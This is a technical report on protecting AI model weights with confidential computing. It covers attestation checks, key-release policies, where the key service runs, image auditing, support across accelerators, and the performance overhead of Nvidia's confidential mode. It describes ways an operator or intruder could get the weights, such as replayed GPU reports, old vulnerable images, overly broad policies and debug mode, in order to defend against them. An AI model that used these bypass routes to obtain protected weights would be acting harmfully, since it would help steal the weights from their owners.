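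A program called the verifier checks the evidence before the KMS releases the key. In Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, it first sends the server a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The server must then collect new evidence from the processor, the GPU and its own software, all tied to that number. The verifier needs to check at least the following:

| Check | What the operator could do without it |
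|---|---|
| Signature and chip maker's certificates | Write a false report without using a TEE |
| Measurements of the software | Run its own program in a genuine TEE and have it output the key |
| Firmware versions | Load old firmware with a known flaw |
| Debug setting | Read the TEE's memory with a debugger |
| Nonce | Resend a report from before it changed the machine |
| GPU's report | Attach a GPU with confidential mode off and copy the weights from its memory |

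The nonce matters more for the GPU than for the processor. If the operator resent an old processor report, the KMS would encrypt the data key so that only a private key lost when the earlier virtual machine shut down could decrypt it. An old GPU report has no such safeguard, so the operator could record one while the GPU was in confidential mode, switch the mode off, and then resend the report.

A fresh nonce still doesn't prove that the processor and the GPU are connected. The operator could forward the nonce to a genuine GPU in another server and present that GPU's report, while the GPU attached to the virtual machine runs unprotected. The approved software has to prevent this by requesting the report from the GPU at the other end of the driver's SPDM session and sending the weights only to that GPU. The GPU's report is therefore convincing only if the processor's report shows that the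 approved driver is running.

The model owner also has to decide who runs the verifier. In Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the server sends its evidence to a key broker, which stands between the server and the KMS. The broker forwards the evidence to an attestation service, which compares the measurements with a list of approved values and can pass some of the checks to online services run by Nvidia or Intel. In the NIST design described in *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), the server itself gets a signed token from Intel's service and takes it to the broker. In both designs, whoever controls the verifier could approve a false server, so the model owner shouldn't let the operator run it.

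The approved values come from several companies. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* records the GPU's firmware and confidential mode, the virtualisation software, the image's hash and any administrative access, and lists who is responsible for each group of settings. An error in one entry can stop a legitimate server from loading the model. An overly broad entry is worse, because it may allow a server that should fail the check to load the model.

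### Releasing the key

If the evidence passes, the broker applies the owner's key-release policy and requests the data key from the KMS. With envelope encryption, the server supplies the wrapped key and the KMS unwraps it. The reply is encrypted with the public key from the report. The server decrypts it with the private key and can then use the data key to decrypt the weights in its protected memory.

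In the design by Bartock and colleagues, the KMS has its own policy, which gives some protection against a mistake in the broker's policy. However, the KMS sends the data key to the broker, which then encrypts it for the server. An intruder in the broker could take the key before it is encrypted, so the broker needs to be as secure as the KMS.

The key-release policy in the NIST draft's demonstration, which is printed in full, omits the most important check, a measurement of the program. It requires only that the request come from a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. It also turns off the option that enforces up-to-date firmware and other trusted components, although the accompanying text says they must be current. As printed, the policy would let any program in a TDX virtual machine obtain the key if it could reach the broker and present a valid token.

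This demonstration protects only a small model that predicts diabetes risk. Bartock and colleagues say elsewhere that a policy may require a specific approved version of the program. They warn readers not to copy some of the demonstration's other shortcuts, such as keeping passwords in an unencrypted file, but they don't warn them about the policy. A developer who copied the policy for a valuable model would have working attestation but almost no protection from the operator.

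### Where the key service runs

With a KMS, a thief needs permission in the KMS to decrypt the weights, rather than knowledge of the key, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The owner therefore has to consider who can grant that permission, which depends largely on where the KMS runs.

| Location of the KMS | Who could still obtain the key | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's cloud | The operator, and anyone who can change the policy through the model owner's cloud account | Excluding the operator |
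| Model owner's machine | The machine's administrators, and intruders who take it over | Building a secure KMS and checking attestation correctly |
| Inside the TEE | Anyone who breaks the TEE or exploits the program in it | Keeping the key through a restart |

The operator's cloud KMS is the most convenient choice, since some cloud KMSs have built-in support for releasing keys only to attested servers. But a thief who steals an administrator account can edit the policy so that the KMS unwraps the data key for an ordinary computer without attestation.

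Even without a stolen account, the operator has physical and network access to its own KMS and could bypass the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that a KMS in the operator's cloud undermines the guarantee that the operator can't reach the weights. An owner who distrusts the cloud provider therefore has to put the KMS somewhere else, but keeping it in the provider's cloud may still be useful if the owner only fears an intruder on one of the provider's servers.

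If the model owner runs the key management service (KMS) on their own machine, the operator no longer holds the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the key-release policy. That is true for an attacker who has only the cloud account, but someone who takes over the owner's machine could edit the policy there. The owner also has to secure the connection to the server, store the keys safely and write software that validates attestation reports. A mistake in that software could let a malicious image pass attestation.

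If the KMS runs inside the TEE, the key can be created there and never leave, which RAND's top two security levels in effect require. No administrator can then obtain the key by editing a policy. But a TEE may have no safe place to store the key when it shuts down. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest running the TEE permanently and keeping the key in its encrypted memory. If the TEE lost power, the key would be lost and the encrypted weights would be unreadable. The owner would need another copy of the weights, which would also need protection.

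The KMS's location is less clear in Nvidia's design for running proprietary models on a customer's own servers. Nvidia states in its *Conclusion* that the model provider controls the keys, but the design also has the provider upload them to "an on-prem KMS". If this KMS is on the customer's premises, the customer has physical access to it. By Pattern Labs and Anthropic's standard, software policies alone wouldn't be enough to keep the key from the customer, so the KMS would also need hardware protection.

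Wherever the KMS runs, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of it to decrypt weights. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to load the model. A server that runs for weeks needs the key only at the start, so this can greatly reduce the time when a thief could use a stolen account. Logs are less useful against theft because they reveal it only after the thief has the key.

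### Auditing the approved program

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. A program that sent the decrypted weights to an unauthorized party would still receive the key if its measurement were on the approved list, so someone has to examine the program before approving it.

In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program is a general loader that receives a model, decrypts it and runs it. The loader contains no secrets, because its image is unencrypted and anyone who has the image can reverse-engineer it. It receives the model's architecture as encrypted data along with the weights, so one loader can run many models and may not need to change often. This makes a thorough audit more worthwhile.

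This is harder with a fast inference server, because developers often adapt its code to a particular architecture. Showing that code to the operator or the public could reveal part of what the owner wants to hide. The owner could encrypt the adapted code and have the loader fetch it along with the weights, but then outsiders could learn nothing about that code from the loader's measurement.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the source code. The model owner and the operator can share ownership of it, or they can publish it so that users can check it too. Only the model owner needs to audit the code if the sole goal is to protect the weights.

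Auditing the source code isn't enough, because the server runs a compiled program that may differ from the source. Whoever runs the build can add malicious code during compilation, and so can an attacker who takes over the build machine. If the operator builds the image, the model owner can't be sure it doesn't leak the weights.

With a reproducible build, each party can check that the published image came from a given source by compiling that source and confirming that the result matches the image exactly. Every step has to be reproducible, including compiling the program, assembling the container and packaging it for the TEE, because even a timestamp or a slightly different library version can change the measurement. Where an exact match isn't possible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, but this takes more judgment and leaves more room for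 a hidden change.

Reproducible builds reveal tampering on one party's machine, but not a flaw that all the parties share. If they all use the same compromised compiler, they all get the same malicious program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk on Intel's SGX in which the speakers showed that a build process downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with access to the network could have replaced them.

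### Libraries and outgoing connections

Most of the code in an image comes from outside the company that builds it. That code may include a Linux kernel, a Python interpreter and PyTorch, a widely used library for running AI models. All of it runs inside the TEE, so a flaw in any part could expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty container, adding only the code the program needs and auditing all of that code.

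Nvidia's image contains only the inference server, the attestation client, the startup code, the GPU libraries and a few functions for certificates and health checks. It disables remote login, and any emergency access requires separate approval. An administrator who logs in to the virtual machine is inside the TEE, so approving emergency access means trusting everyone who can use it.

Even this short list includes a lot of code. Parts of Nvidia's GPU software are closed-source, so an outside auditor can confirm that the image contains Nvidia's official version but can't fully inspect it. A hostile operator also has more ways to exploit a bug than an ordinary user of the model, because it carries the TEE's network traffic and can send malformed replies to the programs inside that look up addresses, open secure connections or contact the KMS.

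Limits on outgoing connections make it harder to steal the weights through such a bug. In the reference design, the TEE can communicate only through a tunnel to the host. AWS's version, Nitro Enclaves, uses a list of the outside services the program may contact. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that such a list can be too broad or become outdated when the program changes.

The list helps against an outsider who exploits the inference server over the internet, but not against the operator, because the proxy that enforces it runs on the host, which the operator controls. To keep unencrypted weights from the operator, the program itself must refuse to send them, but an attacker who has taken over the program can remove that restriction. A limit on the volume of outgoing data, enforced by equipment that the model owner controls, would at least slow the theft. At one megabyte per second, copying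 a terabyte takes more than eleven days.

### Updates, old images and debug mode

Any change to the measured software changes its measurements. In Nvidia's design, someone has to record and approve the new values before the production keys become available again. An urgent security patch for the kernel therefore needs the same approval as a new feature. If approval is slow, the operator has to choose between running the flawed version and taking the model offline.

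The owner can approve each update by adding its measurement to the key-release policy. To avoid editing the policy every time, the owner can instead have it accept any image with a valid signature from a chosen key. Anyone who can edit the policy or sign with that key can approve a program that leaks the weights. An owner worried about a bribed employee should therefore require approval from more than one person and keep developers from approving their own code.

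Approving a new image doesn't remove the old one. Suppose the developers release a new image to fix a bug that lets an attacker take over the program. If the policy still accepts the old measurement, the operator can start a saved copy of the old image. Its attestation report will be genuine, and the KMS will send the key. The operator can then exploit the bug to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

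The owner can prevent a server running an old, flawed image from receiving the key by removing that image's measurement from the policy as soon as the corrected version is ready. With signed images, the policy needs a minimum version number or a list of withdrawn images, because the old signature remains valid. The same applies to firmware. Nvidia's verifier also rejects evidence that depends on certificates or other supporting data that the issuer has revoked, but it needs current revocation information.

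Revocation stops the KMS from releasing the key again, but it can't take the key back from a server that already has it. A server running the old, vulnerable image can keep the weights loaded for as long as the operator leaves it on. The model owner can ask the operator to shut the server down, but a hostile operator could keep it running and attack it.

Debug mode, which lets developers inspect a TEE during development, creates a similar risk even if the program has no bugs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the weights can be decrypted in a TEE in debug mode, they can probably be decrypted outside a TEE too. Developers can avoid the problem by testing with dummy weights and a separate key, and by having the policy for the real weights reject every report that shows debug mode is on.

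### Encrypted files that a thief keeps

Storing the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key together is safe only while attackers can't use the KMS's key. A thief who copies both can wait for a mistake in the KMS's policy that lets them unwrap the data key. Wrapping the data key again with a new KMS key doesn't prevent this, because the thief still has the old wrapped copy. The owner also has to destroy the old KMS key or permanently disable it.

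Quantum computers may eventually make it easier to attack the key's delivery to the server than the encrypted weight file. Experts expect AES with 256-bit keys to withstand quantum computers much better than RSA, an older public-key method that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. In the NIST draft, the server uses an RSA key pair to receive the data key. The operator carries the server's traffic and can record this exchange. If the surrounding TLS connection also depends on a method that quantum computers can break, the operator could eventually recover the data key from the recording and decrypt a saved copy of the weights. The owner can reduce this risk by delivering the key with quantum-resistant encryption from the start, since switching later doesn't protect exchanges already recorded.

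## Accelerators without Nvidia's confidential mode

AI developers also run their models on chips that lack Nvidia's confidential mode. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips as well as Nvidia GPUs, and in October 2025 OpenAI announced deals with AMD and Broadcom for more chips. Strong protection on one kind of chip helps little if the same weights are also on a less protected one. A developer could keep its most valuable models on the best-protected hardware, but this gets harder with each kind of chip it adds.

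### Native and attached accelerators

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect weights on an accelerator, their general term for GPUs and other AI chips. The first is to use a native accelerator, which is itself a TEE. It decrypts the weights in its own private memory, disables debugging and produces its own attestation report. The second is to connect an accelerator without these features to a TEE on the CPU.

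The weights can reach a native accelerator in two ways. In Nvidia's design, the confidential virtual machine decrypts them and encrypts them again for the GPU, so the CPU needs a TEE too. With end-to-end transfer, only the accelerator can get the key, either because it generated the key or because the KMS checks the accelerator's attestation report before releasing the key. The CPU needs no TEE in this case because it only passes on ciphertext.

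An attached accelerator receives the weights unencrypted, so someone who could tap the PCIe connection could copy them as they load. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore call this approach "not airtight" and warn of side-channel and other attacks. The approach also works only with accelerators that can isolate their memory and disable their debugging tools.

One way to attach an accelerator to a TEE is to have the hardware block everything else from using it. For example, the server can let only the processor cores assigned to the TEE access the accelerator. It can also reserve a range of memory that only the accelerator can read, where the TEE writes the weights.

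The other way is to treat the whole virtual machine as the TEE, which puts the accelerator inside the boundary without special handling. But this also puts the virtual machine's operating system and services inside the boundary, and a smaller TEE could exclude them.

### Amazon's Nitro System

Trainium servers get their isolation from the Nitro System, the platform under Amazon's rented virtual machines (EC2 instances). On a conventional server, the software for networking, storage and management runs on the same processor as the customers' virtual machines. AWS moved these jobs to separate cards with their own chips. According to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Kazuya's automatic transcript of a talk by AWS staff, what remains on the main processor is a thin hypervisor that separates the virtual machines and allocates processor time and memory.

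AWS says that no mechanism exists for anyone to log in to the host servers or read an instance's memory. It makes the same claim about data that customers send to accelerators, including Trainium and Inferentia.

This guarantee differs from those of AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, where another company's processor enforces the isolation against the cloud provider's hypervisor. Nitro relies on AWS's own hypervisor to enforce the isolation. It can protect weights from a dishonest AWS employee or an intruder with an employee's password, but not from AWS as a company or an attacker who gets malicious code into the hypervisor.

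AWS also encrypts the memory of instances on newer processors, starting with Intel's Ice Lake, AMD's Milan and its own Graviton2. This helps protect the data from someone who removes the memory modules. But without SEV-SNP or a similar feature, the hypervisor can still read the data, because the processor decrypts memory when the hypervisor reads it.

The security firm NCC Group reviewed Nitro for AWS in 2023 and, according to the talk, found no gaps that would compromise AWS's security claims. AWS has also added its promise of no operator access to its service terms. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the review as third-party verification and note that such controls can be hard for outsiders to check. The review is very unlikely to have covered Trainium2, which AWS still described as upcoming in 2024, or the attestation feature that AWS introduced for Trainium2 servers in 2025.

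### What AWS documents for Trainium

Nitro's basic isolation keeps out AWS's staff but not the model owner's administrators. To keep them out too, AWS offers Nitro Enclaves, which set aside part of an instance's processor and memory as a separate environment with no network connection, permanent storage or administrator login. The enclave can prove what it is running and get a key from AWS's KMS. But AWS wrote in 2024 that enclaves ran only on the CPU, which limited their use for large models.

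In the same post, AWS announced plans to extend the enclaves' encrypted data flow to accelerators, including Trainium2 and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Customers would be able to load weights into the accelerator without exposing the weights to their own staff. AWS also said both chips offered secure communication between devices.

In September 2025, AWS (2025) released EC2 instance attestation, which covers whole instances, including those with AI chips. The customer builds a machine image that gives administrators no access. According to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, AWS's tools hash everything in the image, including the applications and boot process. When the instance starts, NitroTPM, Nitro's version of a standard security chip, provides signed measurements of what booted. The KMS can then refuse to release the key if the measurements don't match the approved image.

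AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists Trn2 and Trn2u, which use Trainium2, as supported instances. It doesn't list Trn1 or Trn3, which use the first and third generations of Trainium. AWS already uses NitroTPM attestation for weights in Mantle, a system that serves models on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, signed NitroTPM measurements back the parts of the system that handle weights.

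In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's terms, an attested Trainium2 instance is a virtual machine treated as a TEE, with the accelerator attached. AWS describes the attestation as proof of the instance's software, drivers and boot process. A signed report from the Trainium chip about its own firmware and settings would be stronger evidence. The attestation also measures the instance at boot, so it wouldn't reveal an attacker who later took over a running program. It is unclear whether AWS delivered its planned encrypted path into Trainium2.

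elsiejang1 found no public documentation of memory encryption on Trainium or Inferentia equivalent to Nvidia's protection. But this is a poor test, because the H100 also protects its memory with access rules rather than encryption, as elsiejang1 acknowledges elsewhere.

### Google's TPUs and AMD's Instinct GPUs

Google's TPUs did not support confidential computing on the chip as of October 2025. A Google representative confirmed this to elsiejang1 at a Confidential Computing Consortium workshop and said more demand might get the feature on the roadmap. Two blog posts about the seventh-generation TPU (Ironwood) had suggested otherwise.

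That chip does have its own root of trust, secure boot and protected test and debug functions, which help ensure that it starts with genuine firmware. But a model owner who doesn't trust Google would also need to be able to check the chip remotely and have proof that Google's host software can't read the chip's memory. elsiejang1 found no public documentation of memory encryption on TPUs.

Google also rents out confidential virtual machines, but these can't protect weights on a TPU whose memory the host can read. Unless Google has since blocked that access, a developer that runs its model on TPUs has to rely on Google's internal controls or switch to Nvidia GPUs with confidential mode, which Google also rents out.

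AMD's Instinct GPUs can join a confidential virtual machine through SEV-TIO, AMD's version of the TDISP standard for direct device access. According to elsiejang1, the GPU has no enclave of its own, so security depends on the processor's TEE and the PCIe connection. An attack that breaks SEV-SNP could therefore expose the weights before they reach the GPU.

elsiejang1 equates this design with Pattern Labs and Anthropic's attached accelerator and its weaknesses. That is only partly right. Their main objection is that the weights travel unencrypted, whereas SEV-TIO sets up an encrypted and authenticated channel. However, the channel can't stop anyone who has another way into the GPU's memory. elsiejang1 also describes what the technology allows, rather than a service that runs large models this way.

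### Graphcore's trusted chip

Both SEV-TIO and Nvidia's confidential mode require the model owner to trust the CPU and the operating system in the confidential virtual machine. Two research designs avoid this by keeping the weights encrypted until they reach the accelerator.

In *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022) built the earlier system, ITX, into Graphcore's GC200 AI chip. They work at Microsoft Research and Graphcore, so they could change the hardware. They added encryption engines fast enough for the PCIe connection and a mode that shuts the host out of the chip's memory. A separate security chip on the board proves the accelerator's identity and manages its keys. The additions to the GC200 take up less than one percent of its area.

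Graphcore's way of running models makes it easier to protect them without trusting the CPU. For the GC200, a compiler plans every calculation and data transfer in advance and puts the whole plan in the program, so the owner can check the program once before releasing the keys. The host then only supplies encrypted data. On a GPU, software on the CPU keeps sending commands while the model runs, so the owner has to trust that software to some extent.

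The GC200 also keeps its working data in about 900 megabytes of on-chip memory, so an attacker has no external memory chips to probe. Every access takes a fixed time, which removes the need for caches and the timing leaks they can cause. But Llama-3-8B's 16 gigabytes of weights would need at least 18 of these chips, and a model with a trillion one-byte weights would need more than 1,100. The prototype didn't encrypt the links between chips, so someone with physical access could tamper with the data on them.

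Vaswani and colleagues measured training rather than inference, using small image-recognition models. ITX made training 3 percent slower for the largest model and 58 percent slower for the smallest. Nearly all the extra time went into setting up the encryption engines, and the researchers expect this setup time to be negligible in training runs that last days or weeks. The results don't show how fast a large language model would answer requests.

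An attacker with physical access to the prototype could also steal keys on their way from the security chip to the accelerator, and the tested version didn't yet check the program's hash. Vaswani and colleagues attribute the exposed connections to the prototype's constraints and propose securing them in later chips. In 2022, they wrote that "significant work remains" before the design could go into production.

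### Ascend-CC

Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) achieved a similar separation in *ASCEND-CC* by modifying the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, without changing the hardware. They worked at Huawei's research centre in Zurich and at ETH Zurich. They criticise Graphcore's design for needing extensive hardware changes and ruling out interactive use of AI software. Ascend-CC works with PyTorch and needs few changes to it.

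The model owner and the user each agree on a separate key with the accelerator, which proves its identity and firmware version in the process. The owner encrypts the weights and the small programs that perform the model's calculations. The host copies this ciphertext into the accelerator's memory and asks the accelerator to run the model. The firmware then does the following:

1. It removes the host's access to the memory that holds the model, the user's data and the intermediate results.
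2. It checks the list of tasks that the host has submitted.
3. It decrypts the programs, weights and data in place and runs the model.
4. It encrypts the result with the user's key and gives the host access to that result only.

The accelerator must remove the host's access before decrypting the weights, or the host could read them. If the host interrupts the removal, the firmware never receives the confirmation it needs to start decrypting.

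The second step is necessary because the host still prepares the list of tasks. A hostile host could, for example, add a task that copies part of the weights into the answer. To prevent this, the owner computes an authentication code over the correct sequence of programs. The user authenticates that code and the memory addresses the host reports for the programs. The firmware compares both with what is in memory and stops if they don't match. Dhar and colleagues support the design with an informal security analysis, not a proof, and they exclude side channels.

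The measured overhead was less than 0.1 percent for Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights. For GPT-Neo, which has 125 million weights, it was 16 percent with 50 input tokens but only 0.91 percent with about 2,000. The overhead is low because the accelerator decrypts the weights once and leaves them in plaintext in its memory. After that, it only decrypts inputs and encrypts results.

Loading GPT-Neo took 50 to 71 percent longer, but Dhar and colleagues report no measurable difference for the Llama models. This is surprising because decrypting Llama-3-8B's 16 gigabytes at their top speed of 6.1 gigabytes per second would take about 2.6 seconds, a tenth of the 26 seconds they give for loading it. The accelerator may have decrypted the weights while doing other work.

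The tests also differ greatly from how a commercial service runs a large model. The accelerator had 32 gigabytes of memory, too little for a model with 70 billion weights, and Dhar and colleagues didn't test several accelerators together. They processed one request at a time rather than in batches. In their design, the accelerator encrypts the scores for possible next tokens with the user's key. The user's own software would presumably have to choose each token and send it back, which would slow down long answers. The scores would also give users more information for imitating the model than the finished text does.

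Nvidia's GPUs were the only accelerators in elsiejang1's survey of US hardware that appeared to offer confidential computing on the chip.

| Accelerator | Own TEE or attached | Encrypted link to the host | Accelerator attestation | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Own, but also needs a CPU TEE | Yes | Yes | Available |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Attached to an attested instance | Planned in 2024, delivery unclear | Instance's software only | Instance attestation available since September 2025 |
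| Google TPU | Neither, as of October 2025 | None known | None known for customers | No on-chip support as of October 2025 |
| AMD Instinct | Attached through SEV-TIO | Yes, with SEV-TIO | Device check under TDISP | Technically possible, use for large models unconfirmed |
| Graphcore GC200 with ITX | Own, no CPU TEE | Yes | Yes, but program check unfinished | Experimental hardware (2022) |
| Huawei Ascend 910A with Ascend-CC | Own, no CPU TEE | Yes | Yes | Research prototype (2024) |

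## What protection costs on a single GPU

Published figures for the overhead of Nvidia's confidential mode on one GPU range from under 1 percent to more than 90 percent. Part of this range comes from researchers calculating the percentage in different ways. In one test at the upper end, a server with a common optimisation turned off took 94 percent longer per token, which is a throughput loss of 48 percent. The mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. The extra time goes into sending commands and data over the encrypted link from the CPU, so the overhead depends mainly on how often the inference software uses that link and whether it has to wait each time.

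### From lost throughput to extra GPUs

If a GPU produces 100 tokens per second normally and 65 in confidential mode, it loses 35 percent of its throughput. The operator then needs about 54 percent more GPUs to serve the same users (100/65 ≈ 1.54). In general, if confidential mode reduces throughput by a fraction x, the operator needs 1/(1 − x) times as many GPUs. When the loss is small, the percentage of extra GPUs is almost the same as the percentage of throughput lost, so a 3 percent loss requires about 3 percent more GPUs, but a 50 percent loss requires twice as many.

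Researchers use "overhead" for both the increase in time per token and the loss of throughput. Asad and Grunseid report an overhead of about 50 percent for one test on a B200, which is the increase in time per token. Throughput fell by 33.5 percent. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a gap of 21.1 percent, which is the difference in throughput divided by the confidential result. Measured against the normal result, the loss is 17.5 percent, and making up for it would take 21.1 percent more GPUs.

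The conversion applies only to busy servers, because a server with spare capacity may keep up with its requests in either mode. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports a loss of 1.1 percent for a model that received a fixed 1.19 requests per second, but losses of 13 percent or more for models under higher load on the same type of GPU, the B300. An operator who plans capacity from the 1.1 percent figure would probably buy too few GPUs.

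### Fast arithmetic and slow crossings

Phala sells a platform for confidential AI, and two of its staff made the measurements behind that post. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that a B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8 percent of its normal speed in confidential mode. They also had the GPU carry out 96,000 multiplications in a row without help from the processor, which took 7.04 seconds with the mode on and 7.03 with it off.

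Confidential computing reduced speed in a test of the GPU's memory by about 9 percent. A loss this large probably doesn't occur in ordinary use. It would slow decode, which depends on memory speed, and some of the servers described below lose only about 1 percent overall. Yin and Wang ran most of their tests once, and they use the results to support claims about large differences rather than small ones.

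Copies between the processor and the GPU slowed down much more, from about 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. This makes models slower to load but has little effect on decode, because the weights are already in the GPU's memory. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports that only a few kilobytes cross the link for each token. These small transfers are still inefficient because each one has a fixed overhead, whatever its size.

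### Twelve microseconds per command

When the processor sends the GPU a command, it is usually to launch a kernel, a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Generating a token can take hundreds or thousands of launches, and in confidential mode each one has to go through the bounce buffer.

Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program without any inference software, so that nothing else would affect the timing. On a B200, sending one command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, an increase of about 12 microseconds. Waiting for the GPU to finish took the same time in both modes. They propose a simple model of the overhead:

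added time per step = number of commands × about 12 microseconds

A step is one pass through the language model, which produces one token for every request in the batch. To test the model, they built an imitation language model with 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each and one more multiplication at the end, so each step took 181 commands. They ran it once with separate commands and once as a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of commands that the processor can start with a single command.

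| How the processor sends the work | Mode off | Mode on | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate commands | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs |

Confidential mode made the step take 2.4 times as long with separate commands, but less than 4 percent longer with a graph. The GPU did the same arithmetic in both cases, which is strong evidence that the commands cause the slowdown.

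The figure of 12 microseconds is less certain. At that rate, 181 commands would add 2.2 milliseconds, but the test shows an added 3.7, or about 20 microseconds per command. Asad and Grunseid don't explain the difference, but they call 12 microseconds a floor because they measured about 31 per command when the GPU was part of a group of eight. Verma and Drean found an increase of 18.6 microseconds on a B300, from 7.4 to 26. The model is therefore better for explaining what makes a server slow than for predicting its exact speed.

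Most of the added time comes from work other than encryption. In a test with real inference software, Asad and Grunseid found that encryption used 0.5 percent of the processor's time during decode. Verma and Drean also attribute most of the delay to the setup before encryption. A processor that encrypts faster would therefore reduce the delay only slightly.

### A test with vLLM

Inference software can't always put a whole step into one graph. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program, splits the graph at every attention layer, where the model relates each token to the earlier ones, so the CPU still has to send the GPU many commands per step.

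Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, in vLLM on one B200 with a batch of eight requests. Confidential mode reduced throughput from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step produces eight tokens, so a step took 4.51 milliseconds normally and 6.79 in confidential mode. The extra 2.28 milliseconds correspond to about 185 commands at slightly more than 12 microseconds each.

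They present this as confirmation of the model, and say the test program predicted the slowdown "to the submission". But they calculated the number of commands from the slowdown, and any slowdown would have matched some number, so the close match isn't an independent test. A proper test would count the commands separately and compare the predicted time with the measured time.

With graphs turned off altogether, confidential mode cut throughput from 246 to 127 tokens per second, a loss of 48 percent. An operator would need almost twice as many GPUs to make up for it. But turning graphs off made the server seven times slower even without confidential mode, so few operators would run it this way. Verma and Drean also found that turning graphs off in vLLM added 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead. Some research tools that inspect a model's internal calculations need graphs turned off.

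Under this model, larger batches reduce the relative overhead because each step takes the GPU longer while the number of commands stays about the same. An extra 2.28 milliseconds lengthens a 4.5-millisecond step by about half, but a 15-millisecond step by only about 15 percent. Asad and Grunseid project an overhead of about 15 percent at the batch sizes of a commercial service, but have not measured it.

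Longer prompts have a similar effect. Verma and Drean ran Gemma 4 31B in vLLM on one B300 with eight requests at a time. The server lost 22 percent of its throughput with 128 input tokens and 128 output tokens, and 11 percent with 8,192 input tokens and 512 output tokens.

Faster GPUs increase the relative overhead, because they finish their own work sooner while each crossing takes roughly as long as before. Yin and Wang report that vLLM lost about 10 percent on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26 percent on the much faster B300, though the two machines ran different software versions. Unless Nvidia also makes the crossings faster, the relative overhead will probably grow with each new generation of GPU.

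### When the scheduler has to wait

Inference software also loses time when the processor waits for the GPU's results. In each step, the GPU chooses a new token for every request, then copies these tokens to the processor. The software's scheduler, which decides what the GPU does next, uses them to determine which requests are finished and which new ones can join the batch.

Normally, the scheduler starts this copy and prepares the next step while the copy runs in the background, so the GPU can go from one step to the next without a pause. In confidential mode, the copy has to go through the bounce buffer, and the command that starts it doesn't return until the copy is complete. The scheduler can't prepare the next step in the meantime, so the GPU sits idle after every step, even though the copy is tiny.

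Asad and Grunseid measured this effect with SGLang, another open-source inference program, and Qwen3-8B on one B200:

| Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second, mode off | Tokens per second, mode on | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,828 | 2,513 | 34.4% |
| 32 | 6,931 | 4,534 | 34.6% |
| 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |

Unlike the overhead of commands, this loss didn't shrink as the batch grew. At 64 requests, the GPU was busy 57 percent of the time, down from 74 percent, and its power use fell from 687 to 543 watts. Both changes are consistent with a GPU waiting for work.

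The remedy is to give the copy to a separate worker thread, which runs alongside the scheduler. The worker still has to wait for the copy, but the scheduler can prepare the next step. Nvidia contributed this change to SGLang, and Asad and Grunseid tested it together with two others. One stops the software from requesting pinned memory, which normally speeds up copies but brings no benefit in confidential mode. The other gives a different clock to the autotuner, which times several versions of a kernel and picks the fastest. The autotuner needs this clock to choose correctly because confidential mode restricts the usual GPU timers, since precise timings could leak information.

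With these patches, Qwen2.5-72B lost between −0.2 and 0.6 percent with up to 32 simultaneous requests, which is within measurement error. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2 percent and the highest was 6.5 percent.

This model is much larger than the one that lost 34 to 39 percent, so the two results aren't a direct before-and-after comparison. A larger model has longer steps, which would have reduced its percentage loss even without the patches. Asad and Grunseid report that on a single GPU the patches cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the normal speed. They don't name the model, but both times are close to those of Qwen3-8B, so the patches probably remove most of the loss on small models too.

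Verma and Drean found the same pattern with a single model. On one B300, Gemma 4 31B had an overhead of about 1 percent with software that Nvidia had adapted to confidential mode, compared with the 11 to 22 percent in vLLM. Their company, Tinfoil, is working on similar changes to vLLM, which have reduced Gemma's overhead by 40 percent in some experiments.

### Two explanations for the same loss

Asad and Grunseid attribute their vLLM result to the time added by 185 commands, but later list it as an example of the scheduler problem. If the scheduler caused part of the 2.28 milliseconds, there must have been fewer commands, or each must have added less time. Because they calculated the number of commands from the total slowdown, their result can't separate the scheduler's effect from that of the commands.

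Yin and Wang provide better evidence because they changed only the scheduling. vLLM's default setting lets copies overlap with the preparation of the next step. On a B300, this shortened each step by about 3 milliseconds in normal operation but lengthened it by about 4 in confidential mode. With Qwen3.6-27B and 128 simultaneous requests, turning the setting off raised confidential throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. That recovered 57 percent of the throughput lost to confidential mode, so scheduling caused most of the loss in that test.

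On an H200, an older Hopper-generation GPU, confidential mode removed the setting's benefit but didn't make it harmful. An operator should therefore test the setting on its own hardware before changing it.

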